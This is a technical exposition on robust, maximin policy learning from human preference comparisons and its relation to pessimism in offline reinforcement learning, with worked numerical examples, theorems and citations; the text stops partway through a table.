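The idea predates the training of language models on preferences. In *A Game-Theoretic Approach to Apprenticeship Learning* (2007), Syed and Schapire studied a learner that watches an expert act but does not know the reward. They assumed that the true reward was a weighted average of known features, and they looked for the policy with the greatest worst-case gain over the expert. The expert is the reference policy, and the plausible set contains every such average, with no preference data to narrow it.

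They described the problem as a zero-sum game in which one player chooses a policy and the other chooses the reward weights. Players may randomise, so the policy player can draw one of several policies at the start and follow it throughout. The game then has the same value whichever player moves first, by von Neumann's minimax theorem. In the three-response example, the highest worst-case gain over B is 0.44, which is also the lowest reward that the highest-reward response can have under any function in the ellipse.

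The algorithm solves the game in rounds. In each round, it finds the best policy for the current weights, then shifts weight towards features on which that policy does poorly relative to the expert. The final policy is drawn at random from the policies found in all rounds. Each round only requires solving an ordinary reinforcement-learning problem with a known reward, so the algorithm never has to list all possible policies.

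Syed and Schapire tested it in a small driving simulator with features for speed, avoiding collisions and staying on the road. One expert drove fast and had 1.1 collisions per second. The policy learned from this expert drove equally fast but had 0.5 collisions per second. Another expert drove slowly, tried to hit other cars, and had 2.23 collisions per second. The policy learned from that expert drove at medium speed and had no collisions.

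These improvements depended on knowing that more of each feature was good. Syed and Schapire note that if the learner also includes the negative of every feature, which allows for collisions being desirable, the worst-case gain falls to zero and the learner imitates the expert. If the plausible set is wide enough, the rule provides no reason to change, as in the three-response example with A or C as the reference.

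### Different people and wrong labels

*MaxMin-RLHF* (Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues, 2024) has a similar name but addresses a different problem, because it takes the minimum over groups of people rather than over plausible rewards. Its policy maximises the value for the worst-off group, less a KL penalty, following the egalitarian principle in social choice theory. Each group's reward function is correct for that group, so more data can make the functions more precise but cannot remove a disagreement between groups. When the uncertainty is about a single true reward, enough informative data shrink the plausible set until the maximin policy and the policy trained on the fitted reward perform almost equally well.

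In the earlier case of 70 people who always prefer A and 30 who always prefer B, suppose each group gives its favourite a reward of 1 and the other response 0. The egalitarian policy produces each response half the time, whatever the sizes of the groups. The maximin rule applied to the pooled data, with B as the reference and only these two responses available, always produces A.

To find the groups, Chakraborty and colleagues assign each person to the reward model that best explains their choices, refit each model on the people assigned to it, and repeat. Training then updates the policy to improve its value for whichever group currently has the lowest. In a test with simulated users, a single reward model's accuracy on the smaller group's preferences fell from 70% when the groups were equal to 42% when they were split ten to one. Policies trained with MaxMin-RLHF on equal groups won 57.5%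 and 60.0% of comparisons with the starting model, judged by each group's preferences. Training with a single reward model on equal groups gave 56.0% and 52.0%. This comparison is fairer than the one with the ten-to-one split, where the smaller group's win rate was 45.1%, but the tests used only 50 prompts.

Arbitrary constants are a problem here too, because the MaxMin-RLHF objective subtracts no reference value. If the fitted function for the people who prefer B scored both responses 5 points lower, that group would always appear worst off and the policy would always produce B. *SharedRep-RLHF* (2025) combines the two kinds of minimum by placing a confidence set around each group's reward and using the lowest value in that set as the group's value.

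Wrong labels are a separate problem because they can move the plausible set away from the true reward. Zhou and colleagues consider an adversary who inspects the dataset and changes up to a fixed fraction of the labels. They use the same pessimistic objective, but its guarantee requires a confidence set wide enough to contain the true reward despite the changed labels.

An ordinary plausible set makes no such allowance. In the three-response example, changing one of the 104 labels, C's only loss, to a win raises C's lowest plausible reward under the likelihood cut-off from −0.96 to 0.48, above A's 0.43. With B as the reference, the same change raises C's share in the maximin policy from about 6% to 27%.

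## Why should the robust policy do better on the true reward?

The maximin rule scores a policy by its lowest gain over the reference policy across the plausible set. If the true reward is in that set, the policy's true gain is at least its score. How strongly this guarantee supports the maximin policy depends on how well the comparisons cover the policies we want to match.

### The argument

Let G(π, r) = J(π, r) − J(π_ref, r) be the gain of policy π over the reference policy π_ref under reward function r. Let π_rob be the maximin policy and π* any policy we want to compare it with.

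1. The true reward r* is in the plausible set, so the true gain of π_rob is at least its lowest gain over the set.
2. By definition, no candidate has a higher lowest gain than π_rob, so its lowest gain is at least that of π*.
3. The true gain of π_rob is therefore at least the lowest gain of π*.

Subtracting both sides of the third statement from the true gain of π* gives

J(π*, r*) − J(π_rob, r*) ≤ G(π*, r*) − min over r in the plausible set of G(π*, r).

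The right-hand side is the largest amount by which any plausible reward function underestimates the comparison policy's gain. It does not depend on the responses that π_rob produces.

A policy trained on one fitted reward lacks this protection, because its shortfall depends both on how far the fit underrates the comparison policy and on how far it overrates the trained policy. Xiong, Dong and colleagues (2023), in *Iterative Preference Learning from Human Feedback*, explain why the second error is hard to control: the reward error and the policy depend on the same data, so standard results about independent errors don't apply. The maximin argument avoids this problem because the score of π_rob can't be too high.

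In the three-response example, with B as the reference, the maximin policy (about 95% A and 5% C) earns at least 0.44 more than always producing B if the true rewards lie in the ellipse. The fitted policy, which always produces C, could earn as much as 1.16 less than always producing B. The maximin policy earns at most 0.10 less than always producing A, but it could earn up to 2.4 less than always producing C, because C's reward might be very high. These limits hold in roughly 85% of datasets, which is how often the ellipse contains both true rewards.

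If the comparison policy is the reference policy, the right-hand side of the inequality is zero, so the maximin policy does no worse than the reference policy on the true reward, however few comparisons there are. If the developer has to estimate the reference value from n recorded samples, the result holds only up to an error of order √(log(1/δ)/n), where δ is the allowed chance of failure. This guarantee may not imply any improvement, since returning the reference policy unchanged would also satisfy it.

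Xiong and colleagues prove a similar guarantee for linear rewards when the value of a policy includes the KL penalty, as it usually does for language models. If the reference policy is also the policy from which training starts, its penalty is zero. The maximin policy can then match its penalised value only by earning more true reward, by at least β times the KL divergence between the two policies. Xiong and colleagues also analyse a simpler method that lowers the reward of each response separately. Its bound is looser, but a developer can use the lowered rewards directly in proximal policy optimisation.

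### Measuring coverage

The inequality becomes useful once we can say how far a plausible function might underrate the comparison policy. Every plausible function roughly agrees with the true reward about pairs like those in the data. Zhan and colleagues define a concentrability coefficient that measures how well this agreement carries over to the comparison policy. For each reward function r in the class, they take the ratio

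(amount by which r underrates the gain of π*) / (root-mean-square error of r on the reward gaps in the data),

and the coefficient C(π*) is the largest such ratio, or zero if all the ratios are negative. A coefficient of 5 means that a function with a typical error of 0.1 on recorded pairs could underrate the comparison policy's gain by 0.5.

In the three-response example, 100 of the 104 comparisons involve A and four involve C. With B as the reference, the coefficient is √(104/100) = 1.02 for always producing A and √(104/4) = 5.10 for always producing C. It would be infinite for always producing a fourth response that nobody had compared, because a reward function could match all the data and still be wrong about that response by any amount.

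The numbers 104/100 and 104/4 are ratios of probabilities. For example, always producing C gives C a probability of 1, whereas it supplied 4/104 of the responses compared with B, so the ratio is 104/4. Zhan and colleagues show that the coefficient is at most the square root of the largest such ratio when the reference is the distribution that supplied the other member of each pair. It can be much smaller if the reward class links responses to each other. If the reward is a weighted sum of features, for example, comparisons of one response also provide information about others with the same features.

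The coefficient also depends on the reference policy. It is zero when the comparison policy and the reference policy are the same, which again gives the result that the robust policy is no worse than the reference. With C as the reference, the coefficient for always producing A rises from 1.02 to 5.20, because the gain now depends on C's poorly measured reward.

### The size of the guarantee

The main theorem of Zhan and colleagues states that, with probability at least 1 − δ,

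J(π*, r*) − J(π_rob, r*) ≤ constant × C(π*) × κ × √(log(M/δ) / n).

- n is the number of comparisons. Halving the bound takes four times as many.
- C(π*) is the concentrability coefficient. Matching always-C to a given accuracy takes 25 times as many comparisons as matching always-A.
- M measures the size of the reward class, by counting the pairs of upper and lower limits needed to enclose every function's predicted preferences to within 1/n. For a weighted sum of d features, log M grows roughly in proportion to d.
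- κ is one over the smallest slope of the curve that turns reward gaps into choice probabilities. Under the Bradley-Terry model with rewards between 0 and R, it equals 2 + e^R + e^(−R).

The theorem assumes that the developer knows this curve, that the reward class contains the true reward, and that all rewards lie within the stated range. If the developer also has to learn how actions change the state, the bound has a second term. This term grows with the length of the sequences and depends on how well the data cover the state changes that the comparison policy would cause.

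The proof first shows that the true reward passes the likelihood cut-off. For any fixed function, the ratio of its likelihood to that of the true reward averages 1 over possible datasets. By Markov's inequality, the ratio exceeds 1/δ with probability at most δ. Applying this bound to all M enclosing pairs shows that no function in the class, including the fitted one, is likely to have a log-likelihood that exceeds the true reward's by more than a multiple of log(M/δ). A slack ζ of that size keeps the true reward in the plausible set.

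The same slack excludes functions that predict the preferences badly. For every function that remains, the average squared error in predicted probability is at most a multiple of log(M/δ)/n. The factor κ converts errors in probability into errors in reward gaps, and C(π*) converts errors on recorded pairs into an error on the comparison policy's gain. Substituting that error into the inequality above completes the proof.

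Zhu and colleagues prove the corresponding result for rewards that are weighted sums of features. The shortfall is at most twice their algorithm's uncertainty penalty for the comparison policy, f × √(xᵀ(Σ + λI)⁻¹x), where f is again the ellipsoid's radius and x is the difference in average features from the reference policy. The penalty counts twice because the bound covers both the distance from the true weights to the fitted ones and the distance from the fitted weights to the worst plausible ones. For A and C, with λ at zero, the square root is again 1.02 and 5.10. Zhan and colleagues show that their own theorem includes this result, up to logarithmic factors.

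The choice of reference policy matters here too. Zhou and colleagues point out that λ has to shrink in proportion to 1/n to keep f small, so if x has a component that the comparisons don't cover, the square root grows like √n and the bound might not shrink at all. They recommend choosing a reference policy that differs from the comparison policy only in directions that the data cover.

They also give a bound for a policy that maximises an estimated reward. It is proportional to 1/ξ, where ξ measures how well the data cover the worst-covered direction. In the three-response example, the scarcity of data about C makes ξ only 4/104, or about 0.04, which weakens the fitted policy's guarantee against every comparison policy, including always-A. With B as the reference, the same scarcity weakens the maximin policy's guarantees only against policies that produce C.

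Zhu and colleagues simulated their four-action case with between 10 and 500 comparisons, repeating each sample size 100 times. As the number of comparisons grew, the fitted policy's loss persisted while the pessimistic policy's loss fell towards zero, as the theory predicts. They built the case to separate the two methods, so it gives little evidence of how large the difference would be elsewhere.

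### What no method can avoid

A guarantee might be weak because the algorithm is poor or because there is too little information. Lower bounds distinguish the two by showing how much any algorithm must lose on the hardest problem of a given kind.

Zhu and colleagues construct many prompts with three actions each. For every prompt, a₁ is either slightly better or slightly worse than a₂, and only a small share of the comparisons involve a₁. If the difference is small enough, the data cannot reliably show which action is better, so any algorithm will choose wrongly for a good share of the prompts. Every algorithm therefore loses at least a constant times Λ√(d/n) on some problem whose coverage term (the square root above, without a reference) is at most Λ. The upper bound for the pessimistic policy grows in the same way with coverage, the number of features and the number of comparisons, so as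 far as these three quantities go, no other method can have a guarantee that is better by more than a constant factor. The construction keeps the weight vector's length at 1, so it does not show how the loss must grow with the range of rewards.

Zhan and colleagues obtain a similar result for sequences of actions. Suppose the best policy never produces a sequence more than C times as often as it appears in the data. Then, once n is large, every algorithm loses at least a constant times √((C − 1)/n) on some problem. The square-root dependence on coverage in their own theorem is therefore close to optimal. A second lower bound shows that covering each step of a sequence separately is not enough.

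### What "better" means here

With high probability, the theorem's guarantee holds for all comparison policies at once. The maximin policy then nearly matches every policy the data cover well, including the best of these, and the developer need not know which one that is. The comparison policy can be the one that maximises the fitted reward, but the data often cover that policy poorly, in which case the theorem allows the maximin policy to do much worse.

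The maximin policy can therefore do worse than the fitted policy on a particular dataset. Suppose A's true reward is 0.85. If C's true reward is 0, the maximin policy earns 0.81 and the fitted policy earns 0. If C's is 2, they earn 0.91 and 2. Both values for C are plausible given four comparisons, and the theorem doesn't establish which is more likely. In return for the possible loss, the maximin rule guarantees at least 0.44.

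Showing that caution raises the true reward on average requires further assumptions about the fitted reward's errors. *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) analyses best-of-N sampling when responses follow a normal distribution and the fitted reward scores the relevant features correctly but also rewards irrelevant ones. Subtracting a suitably scaled penalty for unfamiliar responses then raises the expected true reward of the selected response by order √(log N). The advantage grows with N because a larger sample tends to include responses with more of the irrelevant features. The method penalises each response separately, so the result supports caution in general more than it supports the maximin rule.

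### When the model class leaves out the true reward

The first step of the argument fails if no function in the class matches the true reward. Suppose every reward function in the class has the form w × length, and short, medium and long answers have lengths 1, 2 and 3. Their true rewards are 0, 1 and 0, because long answers ramble. People compare short answers with medium ones 2,000 times and never see a long one. The plausible values of w then run from about 0.9 to 1.1, and all of them give long answers a reward at least 1.8 higher than short ones. The maximin and fitted policies therefore both produce long answers, which have the same true reward as short ones.

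The concentrability coefficient does not reveal this problem. It is only 2 for long answers when short ones are the reference, because the model treats the step from medium to long as identical to the step from short to medium. Coverage is always relative to a reward class, and a class that is too simple can make responses nobody has compared appear well covered.

If the reward class is only approximately correct, the guarantee weakens but still holds. When some plausible function is within ε of the true reward for every response that the two policies might produce, the shortfall grows by at most 2ε. However, these responses include the maximin policy's own, so the guarantee again depends on the trained policy, a dependence that the original argument removed. *Offline Constrained RLHF with Multiple Preference Oracles* (2026) makes the related point that error bounds must allow for approximation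 error, which more preference data does not necessarily reduce. More data can even make things worse, because the plausible set shrinks around the function that best fits the recorded pairs, and that function might be a poor approximation elsewhere.

The obvious reply is to use a richer class of reward functions. If the model in the example gave long answers a separate reward, the data would not constrain that reward, and the maximin policy, with short answers as the reference, would produce medium answers. But richer classes also increase M and the concentrability coefficient, which makes the policy more cautious.

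Neural networks are flexible enough to make this error small, but the theory for them is less complete. The 2026 paper notes that fitting a linear layer on top of a frozen network does not show that the true reward is linear in that network's features, and that the usual confidence bound does not automatically apply when the whole network is trained. Zhu and colleagues extend their ellipsoid to smooth nonlinear rewards, but this adds an error term that depends on the curvature of the reward function and does not vanish as n grows. They leave open how to remove it. The likelihood cut-off of Zhan and colleagues has no such term, but the exact search it requires is impractical for a large network.

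### When people's choices mislead

The guarantee also depends on the assumed link between rewards and choices. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026) notes that Boltzmann rationality, a model of choice with the same form as Bradley-Terry, does not capture bounded rationality, because a person would need perfect estimates of the rewards to follow it exactly.

Careless comparisons alone can make the maximin policy choose the wrong option. Suppose the people who compare A with B choose at random 20% of the time and otherwise prefer A 75% of the time. A will win 70% of the comparisons, and its fitted reward will be 0.85 instead of the correct 1.10. If more careful people compare C with B and prefer C 72% of the time, C's fitted reward will be 0.94. With enough data, the plausible ranges for both rewards will narrow around these fitted values, so the maximin policy will choose C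 even though A is better.

The theorem holds for any increasing curve that the developer knows, so the developer can correct for a known rate of carelessness. A 20% rate makes the curve 20% flatter and κ 25% larger. If the rate is unknown, the developer can include a range of rates in the plausible set, which makes the policy more cautious. Kim and colleagues use linear constraints, which don't require choosing a curve.

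A bias that annotators share is harder to detect, because their answers can fit the Bradley-Terry model perfectly. Suppose they judge responses by r* + b, where b is an undeserved bonus for a confident tone. The data then identify r* + b, and every function in the plausible set comes to include the bonus. The guarantee still holds for r* + b. For the reward that the developer cares about, the shortfall can be larger by

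J(π_rob, b) − J(π*, b),

the extra bonus that the maximin policy collects. If the bonus is 0.5, the maximin policy always sounds confident and the comparison policy never does, this adds 0.5 to the possible loss, regardless of the number of comparisons. The fitted policy has the same problem.

Zhou and colleagues use a wider confidence set to guard against changed labels, but it only partly protects the policy. If an adversary changes up to a fraction α of the labels, the bound gains a term proportional to κ√α, which does not shrink with n. By their formula, this term exceeds the ordinary sampling error after about d/α comparisons, or 10,000 for 100 features and 1% bad labels. If the data cover every feature direction well, the dependence improves from √α to α/ξ.

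A shared bias fits this framework, since a bonus of 0.5 changes the outcome of at most about 12% of comparisons. But even if reward gaps never exceed 1, κ√0.12 is about 1.8 before multiplying by the constant and the coverage term, so the bound is too loose to be useful. A developer who suspects a particular bias can do better by adding it to the model. If the plausible set allows the bonus for a confident tone to be anything from 0 to 0.5, a policy gets no credit under the maximin rule for any part of the reward that the bonus could explain. This only works for biases that someone has thought of. Finding others requires evidence from a different source, such as answers whose correctness is known or annotators who don't share the bias.

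### When coverage is poor or rewards vary widely

If the data barely cover the best policy, the theorem guarantees little about how close the maximin policy comes to it. The lower bounds show that no method can reliably close this gap using the same data. A cautious rule can also rate all the candidate responses equally. *Towards a theory of inference-time alignment with unknown rewards* (2026) constructs a case in which both candidates have a lowest plausible reward of 0, so pessimism applied to each response separately cannot identify a good one.

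Xiong and colleagues respond by collecting more comparisons where they are most informative. In each round, they train one policy on the current fitted reward and pair its responses with those of a second policy. If the existing data are diverse, the second can be the reference policy. Otherwise, they choose a policy whose responses differ from the first policy's in directions that the data cover badly, within a limit on KL divergence. A developer with only offline data has to accept a guarantee that compares the learned policy only with policies the data cover.

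Another difficulty is that the factor κ grows exponentially with the range of the rewards. It is about 5 when rewards range from 0 to 1, 150 for 0 to 5, and 22,000 for 0 to 10. The number of comparisons needed for a given accuracy grows with the square of κ, so going from a range of 1 to a range of 5 multiplies that number by nearly 900. Zhou and colleagues report that this exponential factor appears in nearly all existing results.

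For comparisons of single actions within a sequence, Zhan and colleagues replace the range of total rewards with the range of advantages. An action's advantage measures how much worse it is than the best action available at that point. The range of advantages can be far smaller than that of total rewards when rewards accumulate over many steps. But the algorithm they analyse for this case simply picks the action with the highest fitted advantage, and its guarantee requires near-ties for the best action to be rare.

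The exponential factor also widens the ellipsoid of Zhu and colleagues, even if all the recorded comparisons were between similar responses. The slack ζ in the likelihood cut-off does not include this factor. In the likelihood approach, κ appears only in the proof, as a worst-case conversion from probabilities to rewards, so the policy may do much better than the bound when most of the recorded pairs are close in quality.

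## How does this compare with pessimism in offline reinforcement learning?

The maximin rule for preferences adapts an older idea from offline reinforcement learning, in which a learner must choose a policy using only a fixed record of past decisions. For each decision, the record usually contains the state, the action taken, the numerical reward that followed and the next state. The learner cannot try an action to find out its reward. Jiang and Xie (2025), in *Offline Reinforcement Learning in Large State Spaces*, give clinical trials, online education and recommendation systems as applications, because experimenting with poor decisions there can harm people.

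### Lower confidence bounds

The simplest version is a bandit problem, which has a single decision and no later consequences. Suppose A, B and C are now medical treatments that either work (reward 1) or fail (reward 0), with this record:

| Treatment | Record | Average reward | Lower bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | worked for 70 of 100 | 0.70 | 0.56 |
| B | worked for 40 of 80 | 0.50 | 0.35 |
| C | worked for 3 of 4 | 0.75 | 0.07 |

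The lower bound is the average minus √(log(2/δ)/(2n)), where n is the number of patients who received the treatment and δ is the allowed chance of error, here 5%. By Hoeffding's inequality, the true success rate lies within this distance of the average at least 95% of the time. Treatment C has the highest average, but the lower-confidence-bound rule chooses A because it deducts 0.68 from C's average and only 0.14 from A's.

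If the intervals are correct, the chosen treatment's true success rate is at least its lower bound, which is at least as high as any other treatment's lower bound. A's true success rate is at most 0.27 above A's lower bound, so the chosen treatment can do worse than A by at most 0.27. Uncertainty about C doesn't affect this guarantee. The same argument applies to the maximin policy, with a set of reward functions in place of the separate intervals.

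*Bridging Offline Reinforcement Learning and Imitation Learning* (Rashidinejad, Zhu and colleagues, 2021) shows that choosing the action that appears most often in the data can achieve a better error rate than pessimism. If the person who made the recorded decisions chose the best action more than half the time, the chance that some other action appears most often shrinks exponentially as the dataset grows. But this rule ignores the rewards, so it fails if the recorded decisions were usually poor.

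### Pessimistic value iteration

When a task has several steps, an action's value depends on the states it leads to and the actions chosen there. The learner picks the action with the highest estimated value at each later step, so overestimates at the end of a task raise the estimated value of the earlier actions that lead to it.

Jin, Yang and Wang (2020), in *Is Pessimism Provably Efficient for Offline RL?*, split a learned policy's shortfall into the same three terms as the split for a fitted reward. They use the name "spurious correlation" for the learner's overrating of its own policy, and "intrinsic uncertainty" for its underrating of the best policy. The remaining term is the optimisation error. Their algorithm, pessimistic value iteration, removes the spurious correlation by working backwards from the last step:

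1. Estimate the average reward of each action in each state at the last step.
2. Subtract a penalty that is at least as large as the likely error of each estimate.
3. Use the highest penalised estimate in each state as that state's value.
4. Move back one step, estimate each action's reward plus the value of the next state, and repeat from step 2.

The policy chooses the action with the highest penalised estimate at every step.

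Suppose a doctor first refers patients to one of two clinics. Clinic 1 offers A and B, and clinic 2 offers only C. Of the same 184 patients in the record, 180 went to clinic 1 and four went to clinic 2. Without penalties, clinic 1 has a value of 0.70 and clinic 2 has a value of 0.75. The penalty for the second step, choosing a treatment, lowers these values to 0.56 and 0.07. The learner also has to estimate where each referral leads, so the penalty for the first step lowers them by another 0.10 and 0.68. The final values are 0.46 for clinic 1 and −0.61 for clinic 2, so the policy refers patients to clinic 1 and gives them A.

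The shortfall against any comparison policy is guaranteed to be at most twice the total penalty that policy would incur on average. If the comparison policy refers everyone to clinic 1 and gives them A, the bound is 2 × (0.10 + 0.14), or about 0.47. The penalties for clinic 2 again have no effect.

When the values are weighted sums of features, the penalty has the same form as the one Zhu and colleagues use for preferences. It is a multiple of √(φᵀΣ⁻¹φ), where φ holds the features of one state and action and Σ summarises the features in the data. Many algorithms that can collect new data add this quantity to an action's value to encourage exploration, whereas Jin and colleagues subtract it. They also prove that, in this linear setting, no algorithm can improve on their worst-case guarantee by more than factors that depend on the number of features and steps.

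### Conservative Q-Learning

Estimating a separate error for every state and action is difficult with neural networks. Kumar, Zhou and colleagues (2020), in *Conservative Q-Learning for Offline Reinforcement Learning*, avoid it by changing how the learner fits its Q-function, which estimates the total future reward from taking an action in a given state. In addition to the usual fitting error, their method minimises

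α × (average Q-value of the policy's actions − average Q-value of the recorded actions).

The coefficient α sets the degree of caution. If the learner can fit each value separately, this term lowers an action's value at each update by

α × (policy's probability of the action / its share of the data − 1).

The method therefore lowers the value of actions that the policy chooses more often than they appear in the data, and slightly raises the value of actions it chooses less often. With α = 0.05 and a policy that chooses each of the three treatments a third of the time, A's value rises from 0.70 to 0.72, B's rises from 0.50 to 0.51, and C's falls from 0.75 to 0.03. The policy's average value falls from 0.65 to 0.42.

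A's new value may be too high, but Kumar and colleagues prove that the policy's estimated average value is a lower bound on its true value if α is large enough. Leaving out the average over recorded actions lowers every value instead, and a large enough α gives a lower bound for each action. That version is more pessimistic than necessary for judging a policy, just as lowering the reward of each response separately is more pessimistic than the maximin rule.

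The deduction depends on an action's share of the data, not on the number of times it appears. If the dataset were a thousand times larger, with C at 3,000 successes out of 4,000, the same α would still lower C's value to 0.03. The lower-confidence-bound rule would deduct only 0.02 from C and choose it. In theory, the α needed for a valid lower bound shrinks as the data grow, so a developer who keeps α fixed becomes needlessly cautious.

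The KL penalty in RLHF also compares the policy's probabilities with a fixed set of probabilities, but it uses the logarithm of the ratio. A policy that always produces C does so 46 times as often as C appears in the data. Conservative Q-Learning would lower that policy's value by 45α, whereas a KL penalty measured against the data's probabilities would subtract only 3.8β. Jiang and Xie call the logarithm a very weak regulariser for this reason, and cite work on language models in which it did not keep policies close enough to the data.

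Conservative Q-Learning takes fewer than 20 extra lines of code and earned two to five times the reward of earlier offline methods on many benchmark tasks. Liu and colleagues later gave the first guarantee on how much data the method needs when a general function class represents the values, in their 2026 paper on offline learning with partial coverage.

### What the methods share

The maximin rule is most similar to a method that Jiang and Xie call version-space pessimism. For each policy, the learner keeps all the Q-functions that are nearly consistent with the data and scores the policy by the lowest value any of them gives it. It then returns the policy with the highest score. Zhan and colleagues' FREEHAND algorithm has the same structure, but it uses reward functions instead of Q-functions and measures consistency by the likelihood of the recorded preferences.

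All these methods rely on lower bounds, and their guarantees require the data to cover only the policy we want to match. Without pessimism, the standard guarantees require coverage of every policy the learner might choose, which can be impossible. Suppose a task consists of 20 yes-or-no choices and every sequence of choices leads to a different state. Covering one good path is much easier than covering them all, because there are more than a million paths and at least one must receive less than a millionth of the data.

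In both settings, searching a confidence set for the worst function is hard when the functions are neural networks, so developers often treat a network's last layer as a linear model and compute the penalty from that. Jiang and Xie note that this breaks the theoretical guarantee in offline reinforcement learning. AdvPO makes the same simplification for language models, counting only the final layer's weights as uncertain.

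### What changes with preferences

An observed reward gives information about one action on its own, so the lower bound of 0.56 for treatment A doesn't depend on how well B or C works. Comparisons give information only about differences in reward, which is why the maximin rule needs a reference policy. Some methods for observed rewards also subtract the value of a reference policy, but Zhan and colleagues point out that they do this to make the learned policy more robust, and the methods would still be well defined without it.

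Comparisons also add the factor κ, which grows exponentially with the range of the rewards because the size of a reward gap is hard to estimate when nearly all choices favour the same option. In the bounds for observed rewards that Jiang and Xie review, the error grows only in proportion to the range. If the range grows from 1 to 5, keeping the same error bound therefore takes 25 times as much data with observed rewards and nearly 900 times as much with Bradley-Terry comparisons.

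In text generation, unlike most offline problems, the developer knows exactly what state will follow each action, because the state is the prompt and the text so far, and each action adds a token (a word or part of a word). The developer can therefore find a policy's value under any candidate reward function by sampling as many responses as necessary and scoring them. Only the reward is uncertain, unless the model converses with users or operates external tools, in which case the developer also has to predict their replies.

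When the transitions are unknown, even evaluating one policy can fail. A standard method repeatedly fits a Q-function to the observed reward plus the previous Q-function's estimate of future reward. Jiang and Xie describe a result in which this method diverges despite unlimited data and a linear function class that contains the policy's true Q-function. Each round's targets depend on the previous fit, and the class may not contain the functions needed to match these targets. Methods that score whole responses avoid this problem.

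The assumptions about data collection differ too. Jin and colleagues let the person collecting the data choose actions in any way, even adversarially, provided that the rewards and next states come from the real process. Zhan and colleagues assume that the recorded pairs are independent draws from fixed distributions, so their theorem does not directly cover a dataset in which earlier answers influenced the choice of later pairs.

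### Why covering each step is not enough

For tasks with several steps, researchers measure coverage in two ways. Let π be the policy we want to match.

- Step coverage, C_step, is the largest ratio between the probability that π takes a given action in a given state at a given step and the probability that the data contain that action there.
- Trajectory coverage, C_traj, is the largest ratio between the probability that π produces a whole sequence of states and actions and the probability that the data contain that sequence.

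Step coverage and trajectory coverage are both at least 1, and lower values mean better coverage. Suppose there is one state, the recorded behaviour takes the right action with probability 1/C at each of H steps, and the policy we want to match always takes it. Step coverage is then C, but trajectory coverage is C^H, because the recorded behaviour has to take the right action H times in a row to match the policy's trajectory. With C = 2 and H = 20, step coverage is 2 and trajectory coverage is 1,048,576.

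Zhan and colleagues state that this exponential gap is possible for any number of states and steps. Their proof uses a more extreme case, in which the data omit one of the target policy's sequences entirely, making trajectory coverage infinite.

Methods that observe the reward at each step can often make do with step coverage. They estimate what each action earns and where it leads, then combine the estimates, even if nobody ever took the whole sequence. When people compare only whole sequences, the learner doesn't see which steps earned the reward. Zhan and colleagues prove that step coverage is then insufficient. For any C > 1 and H ≥ 2, there is a data distribution for which every algorithm has, on some problem with C_step ≤ C,

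expected shortfall ≥ constant × min(C − 1, 1).

This bound does not depend on the number of comparisons, so the loss remains no matter how much data of this kind the developer collects. The result holds even if the total reward is the sum of per-step rewards.

The proof uses an example with two actions, a₁ and a₂, and two possible reward functions, r₁ and r₂. Only the last two steps can earn a reward. Under r₁, each use of a₁ in those steps earns 1 and a₂ earns nothing. Under r₂, these rewards are swapped.

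| Last two actions | Total under r₁ | Total under r₂ | In the data? |
|---|---|---|---|
| a₁, a₂ | 1 | 1 | half of sequences |
| a₂, a₁ | 1 | 1 | half of sequences |
| a₁, a₁ | 2 | 0 | never |
| a₂, a₂ | 0 | 2 | never |

Each action appears half the time at each step, so step coverage is 2. But both recorded sequences earn 1 under either function, so each is equally likely to be preferred in any comparison, and the learner cannot tell from the data which function is correct. Any policy's values under r₁ and r₂ add up to 2, while the best policy for each function earns 2. Every algorithm therefore falls short of the best policy by at least 1 on average under one of the functions. If the learner could observe the reward at each step, a single recorded sequence would be enough to identify the correct function.

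The maximin rule is safe in this case but cannot improve on the recorded behaviour. Both reward functions are plausible, and no policy does better than that behaviour under both, so the highest worst-case gain is zero. A few comparisons between the sequences (a₁, a₁) and (a₂, a₂) would help much more than any number of the existing kind, because people would choose the better sequence 88% of the time.

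Trajectory coverage rules out such examples, although some loss remains. With C_traj ≤ C in place of C_step ≤ C, the worst-case bound becomes the one mentioned earlier,

expected shortfall ≥ constant × min(C − 1, √((C − 1)/n)),

where n is the number of comparisons. For C of at least 2, Zhan and colleagues prove it with two sequences. The common one has a reward of 1/2. The rare one makes up 1/C of the data, and its reward is either slightly above 1/2 or slightly below. Only pairs that contain both sequences are informative, so if the difference in reward is x, the learner needs about C/x² comparisons to tell which sequence is better. With n comparisons, it cannot reliably detect a difference much smaller than √(C/n). The loss now shrinks as n grows.

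These are worst-case results, and the structure of the reward can make the problem far easier. In the 20-step example, the recorded behaviour chooses between two actions at random. If any reward function over sequences is possible, the concentrability coefficient for preferences is about 724 for always taking the right action. If the reward is a sum over steps, the coefficient falls to √10, or about 3.2, because each comparison gives some information about every step at which the two sequences differ. The number of comparisons needed grows with the square of the coefficient, so it falls by a factor of about 50,000. The two-step example remains unsolvable even with additive rewards because its data contain only two sequences, whose differences always cancel out.

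A language model's response is a long sequence, so small differences between the policy and the data at each token can compound into very poor coverage of whole responses. If a policy is 5% more likely than the data to choose each token of a 500-token response, it is about 40 billion times more likely to produce the whole response. The developer then has to rely on the reward model to generalise from other responses.

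### The best worst case or the most pessimistic model?

Offline methods that keep a set of plausible models use the set in two different ways. Write J(π, M) for the value of policy π if model M is correct. Liu and colleagues distinguish:

- **Policy-centric pessimism:** find each policy's lowest value over the models, and choose the policy for which this is highest. In symbols, maximise min over M of J(π, M).
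- **Value-centric pessimism:** find the model whose best policy has the lowest value, and follow that policy. In symbols, choose the M that minimises max over π of J(π, M), then maximise J(π, M) for that model alone.

The maximin rule for preferences is policy-centric. Value-centric pessimism is common in offline reinforcement learning because many methods estimate only Q*, the Q-function of the best policy. A set of plausible Q* functions shows how well the best policy would do under each model, but usually not how well other policies would. Preference methods for text don't have this limitation, because the developer can score any policy's responses with any plausible reward function.

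Liu and colleagues use a small example to show why the difference matters. There are two actions, x and y, and two plausible reward functions. Under f₁, x earns 1 and y earns 0. Under f₂, x earns 0.49 and y earns 0.51. The lowest possible reward is 0.49 for x and 0 for y, so a policy-centric learner that has to pick one action picks x. A value-centric learner compares the best reward under each function, which is 1 under f₁ and 0.51 under f₂, so it adopts f₂ as the more pessimistic model and picks y.

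| Choice | Loss if f₁ is correct | Loss if f₂ is correct |
|---|---|---|
| x (policy-centric) | 0 | 0.02 |
| y (value-centric) | 1 | 0 |
| x or y, half the time each | 0.50 | 0.01 |

Liu and colleagues favour x because it risks a loss of 0.02 to avoid a loss of 1. However, they compare only policies that always take the same action. If the policy can randomise, the exact policy-centric choice is the mixture in the last row, which earns 0.50 under both functions. Compared with x, this mixture raises the worst case by only 0.01 but earns half a point less if f₁ is correct.

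Their other example adds an action that is never the best choice but always nearly is:

| Reward function | x | y | z |
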